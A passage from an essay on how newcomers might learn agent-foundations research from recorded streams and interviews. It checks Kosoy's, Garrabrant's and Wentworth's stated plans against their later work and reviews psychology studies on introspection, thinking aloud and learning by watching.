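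The charts are the most worrying case for anyone hoping to learn from films of theorists, because we can see which ones the analyst tried first but not why. A film of Garrabrant might similarly show him choose a four-element set but not why he chose it, unless someone in the room asked him.

We can't know from the study whether the analyst would have had an answer, because Drosos and Guo didn't interview the streamers and, as they acknowledge, could only infer what people intended. The analyst's silence might mean that he couldn't put his reasons into words, or just that he didn't think to mention them. The researchers put themselves in the position of apprentices to judge which moments could teach something, but they didn't test whether viewers learned anything. They also don't report how often each kind of moment occurred, so it's hard to estimate how many hours someone would have to watch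 to find a useful one.

### Mathematicians on camera

Programming also has the advantage of exposing mistakes faster than theory does. Wrong code often produces an error message within seconds, and the streamer has to deal with it on camera. A theorist can work for two hours with a definition and not discover until the following month that it is useless.

Some mathematical work gives faster feedback than agent foundations does. Timothy Gowers, whose videos appear in Conley's list, films himself tackling problems he hasn't prepared, so viewers can see what a very strong mathematician does before he knows which idea will work. But the question in these sessions is fixed from the start and everyone can agree on what would count as an answer, whereas agent foundations researchers often spend their time deciding what the question should be.

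Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, has recorded himself formalizing proofs, which means rewriting them in a language a computer can check. The computer rejects a faulty step immediately, so these videos are closer to the programming streams. They can show how someone breaks an argument into pieces and repairs a step that fails. However, the argument already exists on paper, so the videos don't show how it was discovered.

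The closest equivalent in agent foundations would be a session on a small question about an unfinished definition. For example, a theorist could propose a version of conditional history and spend an hour looking for a finite set on which it gives the wrong answer. A counterexample would give quick feedback, and viewers could watch the theorist decide whether to change the definition or accept the odd result.

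### Working in front of other people

An audience can change the work being recorded. In the streams that Drosos and Guo watched, viewers spotted typing mistakes in one gamer's commands and helped three web developers find bugs. One data scientist asked the audience to look through the data for anything strange. Such help is good for the work, but it makes the video a poor guide to how long the streamer would have been stuck alone, or whether they would have noticed the mistake.

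Audience questions also drew out explanations. When a viewer asked a data scientist about an unfamiliar command he had typed, he made up a short example to show what it did. Other questions led away from the work, as when a viewer asked an artist about manga, a style he wasn't using, and started a discussion of the philosophy behind it. A theorist working with one well-informed collaborator might get more questions about the work itself, although the collaborator would also catch mistakes and suggest ideas. The recording would be worth having, but it would show how two people work together, which may differ from how the theorist works at other times.

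A live audience could be a serious problem for someone like Garrabrant, who did much of the work on factored sets while thinking mostly alone and avoiding the influence of other people's opinions. An unattended camera might have bothered him less, but nobody would have been there to ask him about his reasons.

Theorists may also dislike being recorded making mistakes. One web developer ended a stream by apologizing that it "was such a mess" and said that in a perfect world he would redo it without the mistakes. In the most popular comment, a viewer wrote that watching him deal with everyday problems was the best part. That is encouraging, but he was putting a personal website online, and his viewers could see that he eventually succeeded. A theorist who spends two hours on an idea that fails has no working result to show viewers, who might include funders or critics of the whole approach.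 In a field this small, someone could also cite an offhand guess in a post as the theorist's considered view.

Wentworth warns that much of his lecture material is probably wrong, which is one way to make recorded mistakes less embarrassing. Another is to record in private and publish the video once the result is out. Theorists would then have less reason to perform, and viewers would know which ideas had survived. But people would probably be more willing to release the sessions that led to a theorem, and recordings of dead ends would stay unpublished.

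## Plans and conjectures from the interviews checked against later work

Interviews are dated, so readers can compare what a guest expected with what happened next. The three AXRP guests made about ten such statements, some easier to check than others. Kosoy largely controlled whether her first paper covered what she said it probably would, but she could have been wrong about the mathematics when she said she believed a certain theorem about games was provable.

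A count of successes would mean little with so few cases. Theorists also tend to work on problems they think they can solve, so their finished work makes their foresight look better than it is. They drop plans for many reasons, including lack of time, money or collaborators, so an unfinished plan is weak evidence that the idea was wrong.

Of the theorists interviewed, Kosoy has the fullest record of later work. Her 2024 thesis dealt with bandits, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the thesis's approach to reinforcement learning. One of her MATS scholars developed her ideas about repeated games in the forum post *infra bayesian haggling*.

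| Item | Date said | Outcome by late 2026 | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy: first paper on regret bounds for bandits or Markov decision processes | March 2021 | Done for bandits in 2024, and for an episodic form of decision process in 2025 | Kosoy; Appel and Kosoy |
| Kosoy: agents in games converge to rationalizable strategies | March 2021 | No proof in the later work discussed here, which conjectures a different result | *infra bayesian haggling* |
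| Kosoy: infra-Bayesian logic is easier to compute with than classical logic | March 2021 | Not checked | None |
| Kosoy: apply the theory to agents that are part of the world | March 2021 | Partly done; a proposed use in alignment was still hypothetical in 2023 | *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* |
| Garrabrant: infinite case, category theory, computational inference, symmetric factored sets | June 2021 | A later paper on factored spaces exists; the four separate outcomes not checked | Shallow Review |
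| Wentworth: a mathematical account of concepts that different minds share | 2022 | Partly done, with a theorem about translating concepts | *Natural Latents* |
| Wentworth: extend the account to agents and to mathematical concepts | 2022 | Not checked | None |
| Wentworth: natural abstractions are findable inside neural networks | 2022 | Not checked | None |

"Not checked" leaves open whether someone has done the work.

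### Kosoy's bandits

Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had regret bounds for some toy settings and wanted them for more interesting ones. She expected their first paper to cover the basics and prove bounds for bandits or for Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions change the state of its surroundings. Her thesis followed three years later and fits the description well. But work on bandits had already been promised in the 2020 posts, so a reader could have expected it without the interview.

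Kosoy's thesis gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected number of leisure trips is constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable, and can depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. Standard stochastic bandit theory doesn't apply, because it assumes that each setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of results. Adversarial bandit theory allows the results to change from day to day, but with infinitely many settings it requires the reward to vary with the setting in some regular way. That may not hold here, because drivers might abruptly change their habits when a red light gets a second longer.

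Kosoy assumes only that the set of possible distributions depends on the setting in a regular way. In exchange, she accepts a weaker standard of success, which compares the agent's reward with the most it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets from the start. Her algorithm assumes the worst case within each hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so it follows the plan with the best guaranteed reward among the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. If the agent gets less than that reward, it learns something from the shortfall.

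She proves that after N rounds the total shortfall is at most √N, up to constants and logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average shortfall per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The total grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N if, whenever an overoptimistic hypothesis recommends a worse arm, the true set of distributions for that arm is at least a fixed distance from the set the hypothesis predicts.

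These bounds cover sets defined by linear equations, such as "the expected trips to the beach and the cinema add up to this number", but not all convex sets. Kosoy's simplest example for Filan was a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, which takes inequalities to define. She also proves that some families of sets defined by inequalities are very hard to learn. In one family with 21 dimensions, the total shortfall must grow at least as fast as roughly N to the power 0.9. At that rate, an agent would need about a thousand times as many rounds to halve its average shortfall. The forecast came true, but for a narrower class of hypotheses than a listener might expect from the interview.

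### From bandits to reinforcement learning

In the thesis, Kosoy hoped future work would add a state that carries over from one step to the next. Appel and Kosoy did this about a year later for tasks made up of separate episodes. Their framework also allows any closed convex set of distributions, though their bound depends on how hard the hypothesis class is to learn.

The agent chooses actions that should either earn close to the guaranteed reward or help it tell hypotheses apart. Telling them apart is harder when hypotheses are sets. Suppose one hypothesis says that exactly half the balls in an urn are red, and another says that between 40% and 60% are. Draws from a half-red urn can never refute the second hypothesis, because it allows everything the first does, but draws from an urn with 60% red balls can refute the first. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure the distance between hypotheses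 in one direction only. They estimate what will happen next with an algorithm that imitates a prediction market.

Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at a rate given by some power of time. For the linear bandits in the thesis, they reduce the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear.

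For reinforcement learning with a finite table of states, the new bound on the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Researchers interested in games between several learners had already reached part of Kosoy's goal by proving a bound for an equivalent problem, but theirs grew with the two-thirds power. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is better only after enough episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, that takes about 40 episodes for 10 states and about 400 million for 100 states.

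The algorithm is also not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm could achieve the same kind of bound, and a 2026 paper addresses the tractability of robust bandits. The division into episodes is a further restriction, because an agent that starts afresh each episode can't make a mistake that ruins all the later ones. Kosoy had told Filan that optimality guarantees in learning theory usually need such an assumption.

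The 2025 paper gives one reason for an agent to care so much about the worst case, which Filan didn't ask about. A common alternative is to measure the agent's regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, but in some problems of this kind, any agent's regret must then grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Comparing the agent with the best guaranteed reward avoids this result. This is a technical reason for the worst-case rule, and someone who thinks the rule is too pessimistic could still reject it.

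We can't tell from a bound how well an agent will do in practice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* compares the two kinds of agent, and the title gives the result. This is encouraging, but an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case should have an advantage on worst-case robustness.

### From rationalizable play to haggling

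Kosoy's conjecture about games was a riskier prediction. She believed one should be able to prove that infra-Bayesian agents end up playing only rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other players will do, given that they also choose rationalizable strategies. Each agent would then be sure of the best payoff it could guarantee against opponents who play only rationalizable strategies.

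For example, suppose a safe move always earns you 1. A risky move earns you 2 unless your opponent makes one particular move, in which case you get 0. That move is worse for your opponent than their alternative, whatever you do. An agent that prepares for anything plays safe and gets 1, while an agent that has learned that its opponent won't make that move can take the risk and get 2.

This doesn't follow from the regret bounds, which treat everything outside the agent as a possible adversary. Wu, Xu and Yao (2021) studied how agents that learn separately can move towards rationalizable play, but their agents aren't infra-Bayesian.

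Kosoy's later idea about games is more ambitious. In *infra bayesian haggling*, her scholar argues that two infra-Bayesian agents who play the same game repeatedly will typically reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the scholar's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

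Each agent starts with the ambitious hypothesis that it can exploit the other and earn 3 most of the time. Both defect, see that their hypotheses were wrong, and try less ambitious ones. If they lower their demands at similar speeds, they may reach hypotheses under which cooperation is the best they can get. Some of these work like passwords. The agent believes that if it first makes a certain sequence of moves, the other will cooperate for as long as the agent does. If one agent lowers its demands much sooner than the other, they are more likely to end up defecting.

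The scholar proves only part of this argument. Suppose an agent has finitely many hypotheses, one of which is true, and can always return to the starting state of each. If the agent is sufficiently patient, it gets at least what the true hypothesis guarantees. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, so this theorem alone doesn't produce cooperation. The rest is an informal argument that the agents' hypotheses will happen to fit together. In a later review of the post, the reviewer, evidently Kosoy, writes that there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". She considers the idea potentially important but says she is very unsure what a theory of several agents should look like.

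It is hard to tell whether haggling contradicts the 2021 conjecture. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so cooperation isn't rationalizable. If Kosoy meant the move in each round, agents who reached cooperation by haggling would be a counterexample. If she meant strategies for the whole repeated game, both ideas could be true, because cooperating can be the best response to someone who would punish defection. Filan didn't ask which she meant. Even when the date and wording of a spoken conjecture are certain, it can be too vague to check because it leaves out the definitions of the game and the strategies that a written one would normally include.

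### Kosoy's hopes for logic and for agents in the world

Kosoy was more tentative about logic. Convex sets of distributions have natural versions of "and" and "or". The "and" of two sets contains the distributions that belong to both, and the "or" is the smallest convex set that contains both sets. For example, let A be the hypothesis that a coin is fair, B that it always lands heads, and C that it always lands tails. "B or C" includes every mixture of B and C, and so includes the fair coin. "A and (B or C)" is therefore possible even though "A and B" and "A and C" are both impossible, which can't happen in ordinary logic.

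She hoped to use this logic as a language for writing hypotheses, and thought it might be easier to compute with than classical logic under some assumptions. In one respect this is a weak claim, since no algorithm can decide every question in classical first-order logic. She told Filan that she and Appel hadn't proved anything about this, so the hope deserves less weight than the conjecture about games, and the difference is easy to hear in her answers.

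The plan to apply infra-Bayesianism to agents that are part of the physical world has progressed further. It led to a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy uses this theory as the basis for Physicalist Superimitation, an alignment protocol meant to learn a user's values and act on them. She describes the protocol as hypothesized, so it has not yet been demonstrated.

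### Garrabrant's four projects

In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan asked what follow-up work Garrabrant was excited about. Garrabrant named four projects and said he didn't expect to do most of them himself. He planned to think mainly about applications, so his later output is a poor test of whether the projects were promising.

The first was to work out the infinite case and look for applications in physics. He thought factored sets might be closer than Pearl's framework to giving an account of continuous time. But with infinitely many factors, there may be no smallest set of factors that settles a question, which leaves the question's history undefined. For example, suppose the question is whether an infinite string of bits contains only finitely many 1s. You can answer it without looking at the first bit, or the first million, but you can't ignore every bit.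 If the history is instead defined as the bits that all sufficient sets have in common, it is empty, which would make the question independent of itself.

Garrabrant pointed out that this odd answer agrees with a theorem in probability. If the bits are independent, the answer must have probability 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero–one law, and such an event is independent of itself. He still disliked the definition, because many other properties of histories would fail. The interview adds to the plan an example of why the definition has to change, whereas the name "infinite case" suggests a routine generalization.

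The second project was the category theory version that Garrabrant had already partly worked out. The third was a program that would take facts about which variables are independent and search for proofs that one variable comes before another. He had found a couple of examples by hand and thought a program should at least be able to find more, even if it wasn't useful for real data.

The fourth, symmetric factored sets, was the one he was most likely to try himself. It was meant to handle coincidences like the exactly even split of colours in the grue example, because people often assign a probability of one half when they have no reason to favour either side. He suggested adding rules about which parts of a factored set one can swap. For a string of five bits, a rule that any two positions are interchangeable would allow only distributions in which the bits are independent and all have the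 same chance of being 1. He warned that his main theorem wouldn't carry over in any simple way, and described his sketch as formal but wrong.

Garrabrant's later paper on factored spaces shows that he kept developing the framework, with more collaborators than he had during his year of thinking mostly alone, but it doesn't show how far each of the four projects got. The overlap with Wentworth's work fits what Wentworth told Filan in 2022, that he, Garrabrant and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had come from very different directions to basically the same problem of where people's concepts come from.

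### Wentworth's hypothesis and its theorems

On AXRP, Wentworth divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they consist mostly of information that stays relevant far away. His mathematics was about the third claim.

Wentworth's main result was the telephone theorem. It concerns a series of nested shells around an object, where any influence the object has on distant things must pass through every shell. Noise destroys some of the information along the way. According to the theorem, in the limit, only information that passes from shell to shell almost perfectly can still matter. Filan asked about a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the residents' heart rates. Wentworth replied that different information would survive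 in different directions, so each region would have its own abstraction.

The theorem is about a limit, and Wentworth acknowledged that it doesn't measure distance, so it doesn't show how much detail should matter to someone across the room.

Wentworth also described extending an older theorem about summaries from repeated measurements to networks of causes. If you measure the same length many times with normally distributed errors, the average and the spread tell you everything useful, however many measurements you take. The theorem says that, under certain conditions, such fixed-size summaries exist only for a particular family of distributions. Wentworth said that his extension "basically works" with some conditions.

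He acknowledged that the mathematics didn't yet describe agents, so it couldn't show that different agents would converge on anything. He said it also failed for mathematical concepts such as groups, which he considered clearly natural. He expected the right language, probably category theory, to fix this, but doubted that anyone alive understood category theory well enough.

Later work, including the formal proofs of 2023, has made the mathematics firmer. The theorem in *Natural Latents* about translating one agent's concepts into another's brings the theory closer to the first claim, because it concerns two agents and not just information spreading through space. But the theorem applies only to concepts that meet its conditions. Whether people and neural networks mostly use such concepts is an empirical question, and checking Wentworth's prediction that we should be able to find natural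 abstractions inside neural networks is a more direct test of it.

In a review of Wentworth's work, Nate Soares wrote that the intuitions were fine but the technical ideas were oversold. The interview partly supports this view, since in 2022 the theorems covered one of the three claims and Wentworth's reasons for believing the other two were mostly informal. One reason was that babies can learn a word such as "apple" from one or two examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among every possible way of classifying images. This is a good argument that people begin with strong expectations about which concepts are likely, but it doesn't show that an AI would begin with the same ones.

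## Experiments on what experts can report and what viewers learn

Later work can show whether a theorist's forecast was right, but not whether the theorist described their own thinking accurately. An interviewer who asks Garrabrant why he prefers one definition to another assumes that he knows. Psychologists have tested this kind of assumption for about a century, and the results depend heavily on when people speak and what the experimenter asks them. None of the studies below tested research mathematicians. The closest participants were psychologists designing experiments and surgeons explaining operations, so applying the results to agent foundations takes some guesswork.

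### Reasons given afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't tell what caused their own judgements and, when asked, fall back on common-sense theories about what usually influences people. In one test, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it.

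In another test, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example of a category, such as detergents, that came to mind. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them more likely to name Tide. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but they were bad at judging which answers had been affected. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word, more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably experienced one.

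A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier is closer to a theorist's years of work on a definition than naming a detergent is, because it involved solving a problem. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

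Maier then asked how they had thought of it. Many said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord earlier, a hint he had found useless. All of them said this hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had.

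The same mistake could easily affect a theorist's account of where an idea came from. Kosoy may well be right that she had read little about imprecise probability before she thought of infra-Bayesianism, but it is much harder for her to know whether having heard of it helped.

People can also forget that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high-school students discussed busing children to integrate schools. One member of each group secretly worked for the experimenters and argued against the others' view. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. When the experimenters asked these students for their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers, the students on average recalled having been against busing. A comparison group remembered its opinions accurately. A forum post dated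 before a theorist changed their mind is therefore better evidence of their earlier belief than an interview recorded afterward.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has several weaknesses. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they were bad at predicting which influences would have an effect. They acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that people who named a different cause may have been partly right. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises their review as selective and argues that their own data may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted.

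Some of the evidence is also hard to check. Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment in which people tolerated more electric shock after taking a fake pill, because they could blame their symptoms on it. Only 3 of 12 said they had made that connection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The limits of introspection* reports finding no mention of this in the original article. Nisbett and Wilson had drawn on unpublished interviews.

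One of their experiments suggests a way to judge what a theorist tells an interviewer. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the extract without the passage predicted that it would have almost the same effect. Those who had read the passage therefore knew no more about its influence than those who were guessing.

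A theorist's stated reason is weak evidence of the real one if an informed reader could have guessed it from the finished paper. Readers would struggle to guess from Garrabrant's paper that he had kept changing the category-theory version because he didn't trust his taste in category theory, so he is more likely to have remembered that reason than made it up.

A theorist's reason for an idea can also be mathematically sound without being what led him to it. Listeners can check for themselves that Garrabrant's example of two matching bits justifies the second condition on conditional history. They have to trust him much more when he describes how he found the idea or what habits he follows.

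### When people can report their thoughts

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed studies in which researchers had asked participants the wrong questions. In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report what they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory. Later they may be able to retrieve some of it from long-term memory. If they never paid attention to something, they can only infer an answer.

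Some of the questions in those studies were impossible to answer from memory. A participant in the shock experiment couldn't remember why he had tolerated more shock than people in another group, because he had never compared himself with them. Students who said how a passage missing from their text would have affected them were guessing. Other experimenters waited too long before asking their questions, or asked people to summarize their thinking over many attempts.

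By this standard, Filan's questions about how Garrabrant does research were hard to answer reliably, because they covered years of work. It would be easier for Garrabrant to say what he was thinking when he wrote down a particular definition, especially if he were asked the same day. But some thinking happens during the interview itself, and listeners could hear Kosoy work out her advice to middle-aged converts.

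Ericsson and Simon also describe what makes a report more convincing. People can say that they broke a problem into smaller goals without remembering anything about solving it. Their answer is more likely to come from a real memory if they immediately name specific goals that fit both the problem and other evidence of how they solved it. For a theorist, that evidence could be old drafts or messages.

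Ericsson and Simon's best evidence comes from simple tasks, such as sorting cards while stating the rule. One experiment had seemed to show that people's stated rules and actions could differ, because participants put cards in the correct pile about 72% of the time but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out that there were just two piles, so a guess would be right half the time. If people knew the answer on about 44% of trials and guessed on the other 56%, they would be right about 72% of the time, and 44% is close to how often they stated a correct rule. When Dulany and O'Connell analyzed the rules people gave, they found that people placed the card contrary to their own stated rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

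This agreement is impressive, but the participants were choosing among a few simple rules. Another experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss shows that more complicated ideas are harder to put into words. People learned a concept by trial and error, wrote down their current rule and sorted a set of examples. A week later, they and people who had never seen the task sorted the same examples using only the written rules. All the answers were fairly similar, but the original participants' new answers were closer to the newcomers' than to their own earlier ones, so they had evidently known something they didn't write down.

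A follow-up experiment found little loss at the start and end of learning and more in the middle, when people's rules were longer and more complicated. If theorists are similar, what they say is least complete when a definition is half-finished. Papers also cover that stage least, so a recording of it would be unusually valuable, though the gaps in what the theorist says would make it unusually hard to interpret.

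Ericsson and Simon also cite a creativity test in which people who spoke their ideas and people who wrote them down differed markedly in the number and kind of ideas they produced. The researcher linked writing to evaluation and censorship. This supports the hope that theorists say things in conversation that they would leave out of a post, though they may have good reason to reject some of those ideas.

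### Speaking during the work

A filmed working session records what people say while they are thinking, which avoids most problems with memory, but speaking could change the work. Psychologists have compared people who do a task in silence with people who think aloud, saying their thoughts without stopping to explain them. Across 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants, thinking aloud made practically no difference to performance (a correlation of −0.03, where 0 means no effect), although people took longer. People asked to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked in silence.

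That improvement helps the person solving the problem but makes it harder to study how they normally work. A theorist who justifies each step for the camera might notice mistakes they would usually miss. The teaching streamers in Drosos and Guo's study were explaining things to an audience, so their videos have the same limitation.

An average close to zero can also hide exceptions. Some experiments have found that speaking interferes with insight problems, where people have to see a problem in a new way before they can solve it. Looking for a new definition seems worryingly similar. But in two studies with a total of 201 people, thinking aloud didn't disrupt performance on verbal puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong. These are all short tasks, and it is hard to know which of them a two-hour session at a whiteboard resembles more.

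What other people in the room say also matters. Choi and Arguello (2026) note that asking someone to justify an action ("Why did you do that?") is more likely to influence their behaviour than letting them say what is already on their mind. In their study, the moderator only reminded people to keep talking when they had been silent for too long.

This makes it difficult to decide when to question a theorist who is being filmed. If Garrabrant writes down a four-element set and a colleague immediately asks why he chose it, the question might change what he tries next, but if the colleague waits a month, Garrabrant may reconstruct a plausible reason rather than remember his actual one. Ericsson and Simon's model suggests letting him finish the attempt and then asking right away what he remembers thinking when he chose the set.

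Asking people for reasons might even damage their judgement. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes a study in which students rated jams that experts had already ranked. The correlation between the students' and experts' rankings was 0.55 in the control group, but only 0.11 among students who listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. Possibly the real reasons were unconscious, and looking for conscious ones interfered with the students' judgement.

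Garrabrant's sense that factorizations are "extremely natural" may be partly a matter of taste in this way. If so, pressing him to defend it could make his judgement less reliable. But mathematicians can test their taste against proofs and examples, and they have usually spent years discussing it. The students who rated jam had neither advantage, so the result is only a reason for interviewers to be careful.

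Even a recording of someone thinking aloud will have gaps. According to Ericsson and Simon, people tend to say less or stop talking when a task is very demanding, and steps they have repeated often enough become automatic and drop out of their reports. A theorist could therefore go quiet at the hardest point and also leave out their most practised skills. Viewers can learn from what the theorist says, but shouldn't conclude that a thought never occurred just because the theorist didn't mention it.

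Important ideas may also arrive when nobody is filming. Nisbett and Wilson quote Henri Poincaré, who realized as he was getting on a bus that transformations he had used in one part of mathematics were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to this. Nisbett and Wilson use such stories to suggest that people are mostly unaware of the mental processes behind their own creative work.

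Ericsson and Simon find these stories unconvincing because they are anecdotes told afterwards. They mention another possible explanation, that scientists who have put a problem aside sometimes drift back to it for a while and don't remember doing so. Such thoughts are hard to recover later unless the person says them aloud or deliberately remembers them at the time. A theorist who wants to preserve them would probably do better with a notebook or a voice memo than with scheduled filming.

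### What experts omit when they teach

Lecturers usually present a finished result rather than report their past thinking or solve a problem as they speak. In the experiments closest to lecturing, experts explain how to do something. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, say that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Two of the studies that support this figure are about emergency surgery, though people often quote it as a general rule.

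In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the femoral artery. Four described the procedure from memory, and five used surgical instruments and visual aids. The tenth, chosen at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis, a structured method that asks an expert about the goals, cues and decisions involved in a task. The surgeons who were not interviewed this way omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

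In the same study, Clark and his co-authors also report that the structured interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the other descriptions. This second 70% figure compares methods, and it depends on a single surgeon, who may just have been good at explaining things.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) is more useful because it compares filmed teaching with interviews of the same people. Three experts taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. The researchers compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps that three other surgeons had helped draw up.

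| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

Overall, the experts mentioned about 40% of the steps while teaching. They explained how to perform the actions only 13% of the time. In the later interviews, they described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it. The interviewers' questions evidently helped much more than the change from teaching to being interviewed, but even with prompting the experts left out a third of the steps.

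The sample is tiny, and the figure for decisions comes from only five steps. The result also doesn't show that Garrabrant left 70% of his reasons out of his talk. Surgeons can agree on a list of steps for an operation, but nobody has a complete list of the choices behind finite factored sets, which we would need to calculate a percentage.

The researchers attribute the surgeons' omissions to automatic knowledge, which develops through doing the same operation many times. A theorist chooses a particular definition only once or a few times, and may remember that choice well. General habits, such as trying a small example first, are more like surgical skills because the theorist repeats them often. Lecturers are therefore probably more likely to leave out how they work than why they chose a particular condition, unless they consider the choice too obvious or too untidy to mention.

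David Feldon studied work that is closer to theoretical research. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (2010), he had psychology researchers with different levels of expertise design a simulated experiment, analyse the data and explain how they were solving the problems. Their explanations were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more frequent when the researchers were thinking more abstractly, such as when they were building a mental model or assessing the situation.

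This is worrying for agent foundations, where most of the work is abstract. But a simulated experiment is an unfamiliar exercise with a time limit, whereas a theorist has usually discussed a definition many times before recording an interview about it. Those discussions could correct mistakes in the theorist's account, since colleagues may remember what happened, but they could also make a mistaken account feel familiar.

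The surgical studies suggest that interviewers could learn more from theorists by preparing differently. They could go through the history of one definition choice by choice, asking which alternatives the theorist rejected, as Sandia's interviewers did, and what would have changed the theorist's mind.

However, more complete interviews may not be enough to help learners. Feldon and Stowe report in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that students consistently learn more from lessons that draw on cognitive task analysis than from experts' unaided explanations. But the lessons in earlier studies also differed in instructional design, so some of the improvement may have come from better teaching rather than the additional knowledge.

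### What viewers learn

Even a complete and accurate recording is useful only if people learn from it, and viewers are poor judges of whether they have. In six experiments published in 2018, people who repeatedly watched someone perform a skill became more confident that they could do it themselves. Watching did not improve their performance when researchers tested them on throwing darts, doing the moonwalk and playing an online game.

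Repeated watching did help people keep track of which steps to take, but they didn't learn how the steps felt to perform. In the last experiment, people who had watched a juggler became less confident that they had improved after they held the pins. They hadn't yet tried to juggle, but holding the pins gave them some idea of what they hadn't learned from watching.

In mathematics, unlike juggling, knowing the right steps can be most of what a learner needs. Someone who watches Garrabrant factor a four-element set might learn the method completely. But someone who watches Timothy Gowers solve a problem could follow every step and wrongly feel that they would have thought of the solution themselves. Pausing the video and trying to find the next step is the mathematical equivalent of holding the pins. Viewers who do this also learn which steps were hard, even if the expert made them look obvious.

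These experiments tested what people gain from watching without practising, so they don't show that video is useless to someone who does both, as the javelin thrower Julius Yego did.

A good speaker can create a similar illusion. Psychologists showed students a lecturer giving the same short explanation either fluently, with eye contact, or haltingly, from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but their test results were about the same. Wentworth's lectures, which he describes as unpolished, may therefore teach more than they seem to. A viewer who finds a podcast guest unusually clear also has reason to be slower to assume that they have understood.

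Trying to explain an idea is a better test of understanding than feeling that you understand it. According to *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, a Lehigh University thesis, people tend to overestimate how well they understand things, especially causes, and giving a causal explanation can correct this. After listening to Kosoy, a viewer could try to explain without notes why an infinite reward for wrong predictions makes an agent take one box. Someone who remembers only that the reward solves Newcomb's problem will get stuck quickly.

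None of the experiments above compared a video of an explanation with a transcript of the same words. Other studies have found little difference in comprehension, on average, between listening to a passage and reading it, with a small advantage for people who can read at their own pace. Hardly anything in an AXRP interview depends on seeing the speakers, so a newcomer who reads the transcript probably loses little except the tone of voice, which makes it easier to tell how confident a guest is. The transcript makes it easier to stop at a definition and go back to an earlier one. Wentworth's whiteboard lectures are harder to replace with a transcript, which would leave out the drawings.

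## How newcomers use the recordings

Nobody seems to have studied how newcomers to agent foundations use these recordings, so the evidence is incidental material left by newcomers and their teachers. It includes counts such as downloads, people's accounts of their own learning, and anecdotes they heard from others.

### What the theorists recommend

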